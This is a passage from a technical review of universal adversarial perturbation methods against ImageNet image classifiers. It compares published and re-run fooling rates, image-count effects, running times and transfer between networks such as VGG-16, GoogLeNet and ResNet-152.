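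With DeepFool directions, the perturbation fooled 20% of images on VGG-16 at a norm of 32 and 37% at a norm of 64. Kamath and colleagues say their pixel values are scaled to between 0 and 1, but their average image norm of 450 exceeds that scale's maximum of 388. The norms must refer to inputs rescaled so that one unit is about 57 brightness levels, which makes 32 and 64 about 1,800 and 3,700 on the 0 to 255 scale. At the larger norm, which is close to the maximum for a budget of 10 per pixel, their best fooling rate on VGG-19 was 38%, compared with 60% for the best hidden layer.

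Kamath and colleagues prove that the top singular vector of a small sample approximates that of the whole distribution if the top eigenvalue is clearly larger than the next one. The required number of images grows only with the logarithm of the number of pixels. Khrulkov and Oseledets had assumed a similar property for their own objective without proving it.

Another theorem, stated by Kamath and colleagues, bounds the fooling rate from below. Let λ be the average squared cosine between the top singular vector and the per-image attack directions. For any δ between 0 and √λ, a sufficiently long multiple of the vector has a fooling rate of at least the per-image attack's rate minus (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²). The bound is weak unless λ is close to 1. For example, when λ = 0.1 the subtracted term is at least 0.9.

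The proof also has a gap, because it shows only that either v or −v fools each image, and the sign may differ between images. A linear classifier with two labels is a counterexample. All its attack directions lie on one line, so λ = 1 and the theorem implies that one vector fools every image. But a vector that pushes images with the first label across the boundary pushes images with the second label further from it. The argument still proves that the better of the two signs achieves at least half of the stated rate.

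*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) analyses subspaces of any dimension for classifiers with two labels. It scales the gradient of the score at each image to length 1 and computes how much of the average squared length lies in the top k directions. If this share is 70%, the paper's theorem guarantees that at least 60% of the images have a gradient direction whose projection onto the subspace has length 0.5 or more. Under a further condition, such as a gradient that stays nearly constant around each image, this gives a lower bound on the fooling rate. In the paper's experiments, trained feed-forward networks with the on-off units described above satisfy this condition.

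Their fooling rate, however, is defined so that each image can have its own vector within the subspace. Even in a one-dimensional subspace, which they equate with universal perturbations, the vector's sign and length can differ between images. The theorem thus helps explain why attacks confined to a small subspace succeed and why the 100 directions from 2016 were so much better than random ones, but it does not guarantee that one fixed vector fools the same share of images.

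## Fooling rates, image counts and running times on the source network

Most of the methods described so far have published fooling rates for ImageNet networks, with no pixel value changed by more than 10. On the source network, the 2016 algorithm reached 78% to 94%, and the best recent methods average about 96% over five networks. Fooling rates have improved, but the tables that show this combine results from different networks, image sets and implementations. Experiments that run two methods under the same conditions are more informative, and suggest that most of the gain came from replacing DeepFool steps with gradient steps and momentum.

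### The published rates

Comparisons usually include two methods that train a generator, a second neural network that outputs perturbations. GAP, from *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), trains a generator to turn random noise into a perturbation and scales the result to the budget. *NAG* (2017) trains a generator that produces many different perturbations for the same classifier.

The table gives fooling rates in percent on the 50,000 validation images. All rows except the last come from Liu and colleagues, and a dash means they list no rate for that network. M-SGA is SGA with momentum in its inner search. The DM-UAP row shows only the AlexNet rate and the approximate average from Zhang and colleagues.

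| Method | Year | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm | 2016 | 93.3 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| Singular vectors | 2017 | – | – | 52.0 | 60.0 | – | 56.0 |
| GAP | 2017 | – | 82.7 | 83.7 | 80.1 | – | 82.2 |
| NAG | 2017 | 96.4 | 90.4 | 77.6 | 83.8 | 87.2 | 87.1 |
| DF-UAP | 2020 | 96.2 | 88.9 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 90.1 | 92.9 |
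| Cos-UAP | 2021 | 96.5 | 90.5 | 97.4 | 96.4 | 90.2 | 94.2 |
| AT-UAP | 2022 | 97.0 | 90.8 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 91.5 | 94.9 |
| M-SGA | 2023 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 98.4 | 97.7 | 94.0 | 95.9 |
| DM-UAP | 2025 | 97.2 | | | | | about 96 |

The averages cover different networks, which changes some of the rankings. GAP's average of 82.2% is slightly below the 2016 algorithm's 82.5%, but GAP has no rates for AlexNet or ResNet-152, where the 2016 algorithm did best. On the three networks that both methods cover, GAP averages 82.2% and the 2016 algorithm 78.3%.

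### Problems with copied figures

Liu and colleagues copied every row except their own from the original papers. For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues re-ran SGA and copied the other baselines. Copying saves work and ensures that a baseline gets its authors' best settings, but the experiments behind the copied numbers differ in several ways.

The AlexNet column includes some results for CaffeNet, a near-copy of AlexNet with separately trained weights. The 93.3% from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues is a CaffeNet result, and the table in *NAG* has a column for CaffeNet but none for AlexNet. On AlexNet itself, the 2016 algorithm fooled 86.5% of images when Liu and colleagues ran it and 84.3% when Zhang and colleagues did. These rates are 7 to 9 points lower than the CaffeNet result, which could be due to the network or to how the two groups ran the algorithm.

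The GoogLeNet entry for GAP has a similar problem, because the 82.7% may belong in a different column. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* labels the network only "Inception" in its results table and uses Inception-V3 in its experiments with chosen target labels. GoogLeNet is Inception-V1, an earlier and smaller network.

The singular-vector method reached its rates of 52% and 60% with 64 generating images, while the 2016 algorithm and M-SGA used 10,000. Its main attraction is that it needs so few images, which a comparison of fooling rates alone hides. More images probably wouldn't raise its fooling rate much, because Khrulkov and Oseledets found that the rate levelled off at about 63%.

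NAG's rates are averages over 100 perturbations from one generator, so they describe a typical perturbation. An attacker could test all 100 and keep the best. This could also help the 2016 algorithm, which produces different perturbations from different image orders, but its published rates don't come from such a selection.

### Re-runs of the same algorithm

Published fooling rates for the 2016 algorithm vary with who ran the experiment. On GoogLeNet, the algorithm fooled 78.9% of validation images in the original paper, 74.5% in the re-run by Liu and colleagues and 55.0% in the one by Zhang and colleagues. This 24-point spread is larger than the 13-point gap between the averages of the 2016 algorithm and M-SGA in the table.

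When Liu and colleagues re-ran the algorithm, its fooling rates on the VGG networks were close to the original ones: 76.7% against 78.3% on VGG-16, and 77.8% in both cases on VGG-19. On ResNet-152 the rate fell from 84.0% to 79.4%. Their paper contains both sets of rates, and its comparison on the source network uses the higher set, copied from the original.

Shafahi and colleagues also ran the original authors' code, but they reported accuracy under attack instead of the fooling rate. The fooling rate is at most about 100% minus this accuracy, because images that the network still labels correctly have kept their label, apart from the few that the perturbation happens to correct. The algorithm left 40.7% accuracy on Inception-V1 and 36.0% on VGG-16, so it fooled at most about 59% and 64% of images. Both figures are well below the published fooling rates of 78.9% and 78.3%, although this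 run used 5,000 generating images instead of 10,000.

Kühne and Tödtli also got lower rates than the published ones on four of five networks. The 2016 paper does not specify many settings, which makes such differences likely. If a later method beats a re-run by 20 points, part of its lead may therefore come from a weak re-run. A comparison with the copied rate may involve different weights or images.

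Results for SPGD also differ between papers. On VGG-16, Shafahi and colleagues' SPGD perturbation left 22.5% accuracy, which implies a fooling rate of at most about 78%, while Liu and colleagues report 93.5%. On ResNet-152, their perturbation left 16.4% accuracy, which implies at most about 84%, while Liu and colleagues report 90.8%. Liu and colleagues used twice as many images and twice as many passes, which could explain some of the difference.

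### DeepFool steps and gradient steps on the same images

Shafahi and colleagues made the most direct comparison between the two generations of methods. They ran the DeepFool-based algorithm from 2016 with its suggested settings and SPGD with a step size of 1. Both methods made ten passes over the same 5,000 ImageNet training images, with a perturbation budget of 10.

| | Inception-V1 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
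| Accuracy on clean validation images | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy left by the 2016 algorithm | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy left by SPGD | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time for the 2016 algorithm | 9,856 seconds | 6,076 seconds |
| Time for SPGD | 482 seconds | 953 seconds |

SPGD reduced accuracy by 50 points on Inception-V1 and 48 on VGG-16, while the DeepFool steps reduced it by 29 and 35. SPGD was also 20 times as fast on Inception-V1 and 6 times as fast on VGG-16.

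The speed ratios differ because SPGD was slower on VGG-16 than on Inception-V1, while the DeepFool-based algorithm was faster. VGG-16 needs several times as much arithmetic per image, and SPGD took twice as long on it. The DeepFool-based algorithm processes one image at a time, which probably leaves a graphics card mostly idle on a network with many small layers such as Inception-V1. It also skips images on which the perturbation already fools the network, and there were probably more of those on VGG-16.

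Extra passes of the 2016 algorithm would be unlikely to close the 21-point accuracy gap on Inception-V1, although equal numbers of passes might disadvantage a method that converges slowly. Kühne and Tödtli found that the 2016 algorithm's fooling rate was nearly constant by the end of 20 passes. The algorithm had also already used far more time than SPGD.

Shafahi and colleagues repeated the test on two smaller datasets, again with 5,000 images and ten passes. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, the DeepFool steps left 20.0% accuracy and SPGD left 13.9%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a budget of 76.5, they left 24.9% and 5.7%. SPGD's advantage therefore holds across four networks and three datasets, ranging from 6 to 21 points.

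The re-runs by Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. Averaged over the five source networks, the 2016 algorithm fooled 79.0% of images and SPGD with capped cross-entropy fooled 92.8%. They also re-ran GAP, which fooled 78.9% on average.

### How much the later refinements add

The table of published rates leaves out SPGD, even though Liu and colleagues measured it elsewhere in their paper. Putting it back changes the interpretation of the last rows. They ran SPGD and SGA in four versions, with 10,000 images, 20 passes and a batch of 250 for each update. Nesterov's method is a form of momentum that computes each gradient slightly ahead of the current point. The averages over the five source networks are:

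| Version | SPGD | SGA |
|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| Capped cross-entropy | 92.8% | 95.3% |
| Capped cross-entropy with momentum | 95.2% | 95.9% |
| Capped cross-entropy with Nesterov's method | 95.3% | 95.8% |

SGA leads SPGD by 2.5 points without momentum and by less than 1 when both methods use it. SPGD with momentum would rank second among the methods up to 2023 in the published table, just ahead of AT-UAP's copied figure of 94.9%. It beats the re-run 2016 algorithm by 16.2 points, compared with 16.9 for M-SGA.

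A lead of 0.8 points is hard to interpret from single runs. Li and colleagues reported standard deviations of up to 0.8 points over five runs of AT-UAP on one network. An average over five networks varies less, but the difference between two such averages could still be off by about half a point.

The difference also depends on the network. On GoogLeNet, SPGD was slightly ahead of SGA in all four versions, by 2.3 points with the logit loss and by 0.1 to 0.6 points with cross-entropy. On ResNet-152, SGA was ahead in all four, by 1.1 to 2.4 points. The consistency of these patterns suggests real effects, so SGA probably helps on some networks and makes no difference or does slight harm on others. It also needs two to four times as many gradients as SPGD.

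With 10,000 images, DM-UAP has little room to improve on the earlier methods. In the re-runs by Zhang and colleagues on AlexNet, SPGD reached a fooling rate of 96.3%, AT-UAP 96.7%, SGA 97.0% and DM-UAP 97.2%. The differences may be larger on other networks, because SPGD without momentum fooled more images on AlexNet than on any of the other four networks in the runs by Liu and colleagues.

The fooling rates are close together partly because a budget of 10 is already large for these networks. At a rate of 97%, only 3% of images keep their labels, which leaves little room for improvement. A budget of 5 would probably separate the methods more clearly.

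### An independent comparison of losses

Weng and colleagues did not test a method of their own, so they had less reason to favour any method. They trained perturbations with six losses, using the same 20,000 ImageNet training images, five passes, batches of 20, the Adam optimizer and a budget of 10 for each. They did the same with generators. The table gives fooling rates averaged over VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

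| Loss | One fixed perturbation | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between clean and perturbed scores, as in Cos-UAP | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Cross-entropy without a cap | 94.2% | 99.0% |
| Cross-entropy on the change in scores | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Size of the activations in hidden layers | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| Margin between the original label and its best rival, as in DF-UAP | 88.3% | 97.9% |
| Cross-entropy towards the least likely label | 87.9% | 87.8% |

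For the generator column, Weng and colleagues used generators that take the image as input and produce a different perturbation for each one, rather than one fixed vector. They call these universal because one trained generator serves all images. A generator that can adapt to each image has more freedom than a fixed vector, so its higher fooling rates with cross-entropy and the margin loss don't show that generators find better fixed perturbations.

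The first column supports the ranking of Cos-UAP above DF-UAP. The gap between them is 1.3 points in the published table and 7.9 points here, mostly because the margin loss did worse, reaching 88.8% on VGG-16 compared with 94.3% in the DF-UAP paper. The difference between losses also exceeds the 2 points that Liu and colleagues found between the logit loss and capped cross-entropy, so the choice of loss can matter a good deal under some settings.

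The projection may be one reason. Like Kühne and Tödtli, Weng and colleagues give pseudocode that rescales the whole perturbation, and if their code follows it, most pixels stay below the limit of 10. This would affect all six losses, though perhaps not equally. A shared learning rate can also suit one loss better than another, so identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison.

Fooling rates on a single network can be misleading. The activation loss reached about 96% on VGG-16 and VGG-19, level with the best methods, but only 78.5% on ResNet-50. Weng and colleagues attribute the lower rate to ResNet's residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

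### How many images each method needs

The first experiments on image counts used the 2016 algorithm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of validation images. From the same experiment, Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that a fooling rate of about 60% takes roughly 3,000 images. The rate was 78.9% with 10,000 images.

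Singular vectors need far fewer images to reach a 60% fooling rate. On VGG-19, Khrulkov and Oseledets got 56% with 16 images and about 60% with 64. They also ran the published code for the 2016 algorithm on VGG-19 and got only about 20% with 128 images.

This is probably because the singular-vector objective uses every output of a hidden layer. The pooling layer after block 2 of VGG-19, which gave the best results, applies the same filters at 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, so sixteen photographs supply about 50,000 overlapping image patches. A DeepFool step depends only on the gradients of a few output scores for one image.

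Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of images for SPGD on Inception-V3. They made 100 passes over 500 images, 40 over sets of 1,000 or 2,000, and 10 over larger sets, so a run with 500 images computed 50,000 single-image gradients, the same number as a run with 5,000. The attack still became much stronger once the set had more than 1,000 images, the number of classes. A shortage of gradient computations can't explain why the smaller sets gave weaker attacks, so this is the best evidence that additional images themselves help.

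Later papers usually keep the number of passes fixed, so using fewer images also means fewer updates. The next table shows source-network fooling rates in percent from Liu and colleagues, who used 20 passes throughout.

| Source network | SPGD, 500 images | SPGD, 10,000 images | SGA, 500 images | SGA, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.4 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 97.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 41.7 | 90.7 | 68.3 | 90.6 |
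| VGG-16 | 81.7 | 93.5 | 89.8 | 98.0 |
| VGG-19 | 75.7 | 92.9 | 88.7 | 97.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 23.4 | 90.8 | 52.1 | 93.2 |

The effect of a small image set depends heavily on the network. Using 500 images instead of 10,000 lowers SPGD's fooling rate by 4 points on AlexNet and 67 on ResNet-152. With 500 images, SGA's advantage over SPGD is also small on AlexNet, but it is 27 to 29 points on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. The two methods perform almost identically on GoogLeNet with 10,000 images, so SGA's advantage on that network is specific to small sets or short runs.

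The 2016 algorithm did much worse in the same 500-image test, with fooling rates of 57.3% on AlexNet and 16.6% on GoogLeNet. The GoogLeNet rate is about half of what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported for 500 images, another re-run that fell well short of the original. GAP did better than SPGD on GoogLeNet (57.1%) and ResNet-152 (47.6%), but was well behind it on both networks with 10,000 images.

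### The 500-image results on ResNet-152

The methods' fooling rates differ most on ResNet-152, and two papers tested that network with 500 images. The rates are percentages on the source network, and a dash means the paper did not run the method in this test.

| Method | SGA paper | DM-UAP paper |
|---|---|---|
| SPGD | 23.4 | 18.9 |
| SGA | 52.1 | 43.0 |
| AT-UAP | – | 80.5 |
| DM-UAP | – | 83.9 |

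Both papers report a much higher fooling rate for SGA than for SPGD, and the gap in each paper is far larger than the 4.5 and 9.1 points by which their results for the same method differ. SPGD's rate is not much higher than that of random noise, which changes the labels of 8% to 13% of images on several ImageNet networks. SPGD fools over 90% of images on this network when it has more images and steps, so the low rate suggests that the run stopped too early or moved in poor directions.

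The number of updates alone doesn't explain the ranking. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, SPGD and DM-UAP both made about 80 updates of v, but DM-UAP fooled more than four times as many images. Liu and colleagues used batches of 250, so their SPGD made about 40 updates, but it did slightly better than the SPGD run by Zhang and colleagues. Larger batches give more reliable gradient signs, which may have outweighed the smaller number of updates.

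SPGD and DM-UAP also differ in the optimizer and in DM-UAP's inner steps, which alter the weights and images. AT-UAP uses Adam and alters the images, as DM-UAP does, but does not alter the weights. It is only 3.4 points behind DM-UAP, so the altered weights appear to contribute much less here than the features the two methods share. AT-UAP may also have had more updates, since its original version makes 1,000 regardless of the number of images, about 12 times as many as DM-UAP makes with 500 images.

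As with the DM-UAP ablations, a longer plain run with Adam would show how much of the gap is due to the optimizer and to the short runs of SPGD and SGA.

The ranking is different on AlexNet. In the 500-image runs by Zhang and colleagues, the fooling rates were 48.7% for the 2016 algorithm, 84.0% for GAP, 89.2% for SPGD, 93.8% for AT-UAP, 94.9% for SGA and 96.1% for DM-UAP. SGA is slightly ahead of AT-UAP here but 37 points behind it on ResNet-152. DM-UAP is first on both networks, which is better support for it than its small lead with 10,000 images.

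### Why the rate levels off

Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found that the fooling rate stops rising after a certain number of images. The example from the discussion of gradient noise shows why this is likely. There, the gradient at one pixel had a mean 0.05 standard deviations above zero across images, so the pixel should move up. If an attacker averages the gradient over all the generating images, the chance that this average has the right sign is:

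| Generating images | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|
| 16 | 58% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 500 | 87% |
| 2,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% |

Going from 500 to 2,000 images corrects the direction of about one pixel in eight, while going from 2,000 to 10,000 corrects about one in a hundred. After that, the network and the budget limit the fooling rate. A network whose gradients vary more between images than the example assumes would need more images. That could be one reason ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet depend more on the number of images than AlexNet does.

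Liu and colleagues measured the plateau using perturbations computed on VGG-16 and averaged the fooling rates over all five networks. Four of those networks were not the source, so the averaged curve mainly reflects transfer. SGA's fooling rate on VGG-16 itself rises by 8.2 percentage points between 500 and 10,000 images, but this adds only 1.6 points to the average.

The fooling rate of singular vectors levels off with far fewer images than SPGD's and at a lower value, about 63% on VGG-19. More images make the estimate of the singular vector more precise, but the method is still limited by linearizing a single layer. SPGD keeps improving with more images because its loss depends on the network's final scores.

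Weng and colleagues found that on ResNet-50 with uncapped cross-entropy, 100 images gave a high fooling rate and larger sets barely improved it. They conclude that universal perturbations depend on the network's architecture and not on the data, but one loss on one network is too little to show this in general. Their finding also conflicts with the results on Inception-V3 and ResNet-152. Their main experiments used five passes with batches of 20, which would be only 25 updates with 100 images. They may have run the small sets for longer, which would make the conflict with SPGD's 80-update runs less surprising.

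The images used to compute a perturbation don't have to come from the network's training set. Weng and colleagues repeated their comparison of losses with 20,000 photographs of everyday scenes from Microsoft COCO. The average fooling rate for a fixed perturbation fell from 96.1% to 95.6% with the cosine loss and from 94.2% to 93.3% with cross-entropy. They describe the effect as negligible, but the rate with the margin loss fell from 88.3% to 77.5%, so the size of the effect depends on the loss.

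### Running time and memory

The power method is the fastest on record, but it also has the lowest fooling rates. Khrulkov and Oseledets measured about 0.06 seconds per image for each iteration on VGG-19, using one Nvidia Tesla K80 graphics card. At that speed, 32 images and 30 iterations take about one minute, for a fooling rate of roughly 60%. On the same hardware, the 2016 algorithm took about ten minutes with 128 images and reached a fooling rate of about 20%. If its time grew in proportion to the number of images, the 3,000 images it needs for 60% would take about four hours.

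Khrulkov and Oseledets' one-minute running time excludes the time needed to set up the Jacobian products, which their program does once per layer. It also excludes the search for a good layer, in which an attacker has to compute and test a perturbation for each candidate. Searching the four layers they list for VGG-19 would still take only minutes.

For perturbations on VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues report times from 28 minutes for SPGD to 141 minutes for DM-UAP. DM-UAP takes only 5 times as long, although it computes 21 gradients per batch and SPGD computes one. If every gradient takes equally long and both methods process the same batches, the 20 additional gradients per batch account for the 113-minute difference. One gradient per batch would then take less than 6 of SPGD's 28 minutes, and the other 22 would be spent on work that both methods share, such as loading photographs. A faster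 data pipeline would therefore speed up SPGD much more than DM-UAP.

Running times are comparable only within the same paper, because hardware, software and data loading differ too much between papers. Shafahi and colleagues' SPGD run on VGG-16 took 16 minutes for ten passes over 5,000 images. A standard run of 20 passes over 10,000 images processes four times as many images in total, so at the same speed it would take 64 minutes, more than twice the time that Zhang and colleagues report for SPGD.

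SGA's threefold running time on VGG-16 and even DM-UAP's 141 minutes matter little to an attacker who computes the perturbation once. Running time matters more to a defender who has to compute new perturbations repeatedly, as in adversarial training, where the network learns from perturbed images. Shafahi and colleagues designed SPGD for this kind of training.

Memory use depends mainly on the batch size, because a backward pass needs the network's activations for every image in the batch. VGG-16 produces about 15 million activations per image, or 60 MB at four bytes each, so a batch of 250 images needs about 15 GB and a batch of 125 about 7.5 GB. SGA's inner batches of ten need 0.6 GB, and its two extra vectors, u and G, take 0.6 MB each. SGA can therefore run on a much smaller graphics card than SPGD with full batches, although SPGD can also reduce its memory use by splitting each batch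 and adding up the gradients.

DM-UAP needs more memory than SPGD at the same batch size because it also stores an altered copy of the weights and their gradient. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, so the copy and the gradient together take about 1.1 GB, much less than the activations of 125 images. For a model with billions of weights, the copy could take more memory than the activations.

### Results on newer architectures

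The five networks in the usual table are all convolutional and date from 2012 to 2015. Source-network results for more recent architectures are scarce. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on vision transformers, but reported only how well the perturbations worked on convolutional networks. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026), which attacks a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs, cites three studies as evidence that universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks have limitations on vision transformers.

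The dense singular vectors of Kuvshinova and colleagues fooled EfficientNet-B3 and two transformers on only 14% to 31% of images. The same method fooled ResNet-152 on only 36% of images, compared with 94% for M-SGA, so the low rates on the newer networks don't establish that those networks are more robust.

Testing SPGD with momentum on a vision transformer, with 10,000 images and a budget of 10, would fill this gap with little computation. It would also show whether the methods still differ by less than one percentage point on networks where the fooling rate is not already close to 100%.

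## Transfer to other architectures

Source-network rates describe attacks in which the attacker can compute gradients on the network under attack, which is often impossible. Someone who places an adversarial patch beside a road, the case discussed in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), may not know which model an approaching car runs. The attacker then has to compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope it transfers.

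Researchers usually report transfer as a square table with one row for each source network and one column for each network under test. The diagonal holds the source-network fooling rates, and every other entry is a transfer rate.

A transfer rate is informative only if it exceeds the rate for random noise. That rate was 8% to 13% on Mopuri and colleagues' six convolutional networks. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports 8% to 10% for a random perturbation, compared with 33% to 49% for one computed on ResNet-18 and tested on other networks.

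### Averages that include the source network

Many papers average each row of their transfer tables over all networks, including the source. If a perturbation fools the source on a share s of images and the other n − 1 networks on an average share t, the published figure is (s + (n − 1)t)/n, which exceeds t by (s − t)/n. For SGA with VGG-16 as the source, Liu and colleagues report an average of 68.2% over five networks, but the average without VGG-16 is 60.7%.

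Including the source network in the average can also change which method ranks higher. With AlexNet as the source and 500 generating images, Zhang and colleagues report averages of 52.5% for SGA and 51.7% for SPGD. SGA leads only because of its result on AlexNet. On the other four networks, SGA averages 41.9% and SPGD 42.4%. All averages below exclude the source network unless stated otherwise.

### The first two matrices

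Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published the first matrix in 2016. They computed the perturbations with their DeepFool-based algorithm and a budget of 10. The table gives fooling rates in percent, with the source networks in the rows.

| Source | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 63.4 | 62.4 |
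| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 93.7 | 71.8 | 48.4 | 47.4 | 50.4 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 45.5 | 42.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 84.0 | 47.1 |

The perturbation computed on VGG-19 fools at least 53% of images on all five other networks, while the one from CaffeNet fools about 40% on each of the two deep VGG networks. CaffeNet's perturbation does much better on VGG-F, which despite its name is a shallow network built much like CaffeNet. The fooling rate on the source network is a poor guide to transfer here, since perturbations from VGG-16 and VGG-19 transfer best but have two of the lowest rates on their own networks, while those from VGG-F and CaffeNet have the highest.

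The singular-vector matrix of Khrulkov and Oseledets is smaller. Each perturbation comes from the layer that worked best on its own network.

| Source | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52% | 48% | 41% |
| VGG-19 | 60% | 60% | 47% |
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 38% | 44% |

The vector from VGG-19 fools VGG-16 more often than VGG-16's own vector does, and it also fools ResNet-50 more often than ResNet-50's own vector does. Khrulkov and Oseledets found this surprising, but it happens partly because the other two vectors are weak. VGG-16's own vector fools it on only 52% of images, while gradient methods reach about 98%.

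### The pattern in the SGA matrix

The SGA matrix covers five networks, with 10,000 generating images and capped cross-entropy as the loss.

| Source | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.2 | 49.0 | 66.5 | 60.6 | 35.3 | 52.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 61.3 | 90.6 | 81.1 | 79.1 | 55.7 | 69.3 |
| VGG-16 | 47.3 | 53.7 | 98.0 | 93.1 | 48.8 | 60.7 |
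| VGG-19 | 46.5 | 51.5 | 93.4 | 97.4 | 45.5 | 59.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 50.1 | 61.6 | 81.0 | 78.3 | 93.2 | 67.8 |

Transfer is very high within the VGG family. A perturbation computed on VGG-16 fools VGG-19 on 93% of images, 5 points less than its rate on VGG-16. The same perturbation fools AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 on about half of the images.

Similarity between architectures can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is the same in both directions and transfer rates are not. The perturbation from ResNet-152 fools 81% of images on VGG-16, while the one from VGG-16 fools only 49% on ResNet-152. Perturbations from every source in the table transfer well to the two VGG networks and poorly to ResNet-152.

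In the 2016 matrix, the asymmetry for this pair is reversed, with 47% from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 and 63% from VGG-16 to ResNet-152. The newer algorithm doesn't explain the reversal, because Liu and colleagues got 64% and 29% when they re-ran the 2016 algorithm, the same direction of asymmetry as in their SGA results. The two groups probably used different trained weights for networks of the same name, or different code. The best source also changes, with GoogLeNet having the lowest average in the 2016 matrix and the highest in the SGA matrix. Claims about how one architecture transfers to another therefore need results from more than one set of trained weights per architecture, and most of these tables use only one.

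How much transfer seems to have improved since 2016 depends on the baseline. On the four networks other than VGG-16 that appear in both tables (treating CaffeNet and AlexNet as equivalent), the originally reported 2016 perturbation for VGG-16 has an average fooling rate of 62.2%, and SGA with momentum averages 62.0%. The re-run of the 2016 algorithm averages only 40.1%, which makes SGA look much better.

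### How much the method adds

The runs by Liu and colleagues use one set of networks, so their results can be compared. The table averages over all five source networks. The AT-UAP figures come from the original AT-UAP paper, so they are less comparable than the rest.

| Method | Fooling rate on the source | Fooling rate on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm | 79.0% | 41.9% |
| GAP | 78.9% | 50.7% |
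| SPGD | 92.8% | 56.1% |
| SPGD with momentum | 95.2% | 58.6% |
| AT-UAP | 94.9% | 60.4% |
| SGA | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| SGA with momentum | 95.9% | 63.9% |

Replacing DeepFool steps with gradient steps raised transfer by 14 points, the largest gain in the table. *Fast-UAP*, a variant of the older approach, also transferred better than the 2016 algorithm in every test across seven convolutional networks.

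Momentum adds 2 to 2.5 points, and Nesterov momentum gives almost the same averages. SGA adds about 6 points over SPGD without momentum and 5 points with it. On the source network, SGA's lead almost disappears once both methods use momentum, so its main benefit in these runs is transfer. This is clearest with GoogLeNet as the source, where SGA gives no gain on GoogLeNet itself but raises the perturbation's average on the other networks from 63.0% to 69.3%.

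SGA's advantage in transfer did not appear in a second set of runs. With AlexNet as the source and 10,000 images, Liu and colleagues found 46.5% for SPGD and 52.8% for SGA on the other four networks, while Zhang and colleagues found 52.8% for SPGD and 51.6% for SGA. The SGA figures nearly agree, but SPGD did about 6 points better in the second set. Zhang and colleagues appear to have used batches of 125 instead of 250, which would give SPGD twice as many steps with noisier gradients. If that explains the difference, running SPGD for longer could provide some of SGA's advantage.

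### Choosing the source network

The choice of source network affects transfer more than any refinement of SPGD. With SGA, the fooling rate on ResNet-152 is 35% for a perturbation computed on AlexNet, 45% to 49% for one from a VGG network and 56% for one from GoogLeNet. That range is about 20 points, while plain SPGD and SGA with momentum differ by 8 points.

Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) found a similar spread with *FG-UAP*, which maximizes the change in direction of the features just before the final layer. They tested it on six convolutional networks at the usual budget. Perturbations computed on ResNet-152 transferred best, fooling an average of 74% of images on the other five networks, and those computed on AlexNet transferred worst, with an average of 55%. Part of ResNet-152's advantage comes from having ResNet-50 among the targets, where its perturbation fooled 85% of images.

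An attacker who doesn't know the target model can't pick the best source model in advance, but can use several. Liu and colleagues averaged the losses of AlexNet and VGG-16 and computed one perturbation for both. Here are the results for SGA on the three targets that also appear in the single-source tests.

| Target | AlexNet alone | VGG-16 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 49.0% | 53.7% | 66.2% |
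| VGG-19 | 60.6% | 93.1% | 88.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.3% | 48.8% | 51.0% |
| Average | 48.3% | 65.2% | 68.6% |

The combination gains 12 points on GoogLeNet and 2 on ResNet-152 but loses 5 on VGG-19, an average gain of 3 points over VGG-16 alone. With plain SPGD, the average gain is 8 points. The shared perturbation loses little on the two source networks, where it still fools about 95% of images on each.

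The published average for this experiment, 76.3%, covers six networks, including both sources. On the four networks not used in the computation (the three above and ResNet-50), SGA averages 67.0%, SPGD 64.2% and SGA with momentum 68.0%.

A perturbation from two source networks doesn't necessarily transfer better than one from a single well-chosen network. The perturbation from GoogLeNet alone fools ResNet-152 on 56% of images, 5 percentage points more than the AlexNet and VGG-16 combination. AlexNet is a poor choice for this target, and combining GoogLeNet with ResNet-50 would probably work better, but the experiment tests only one pair.

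### Altered weights

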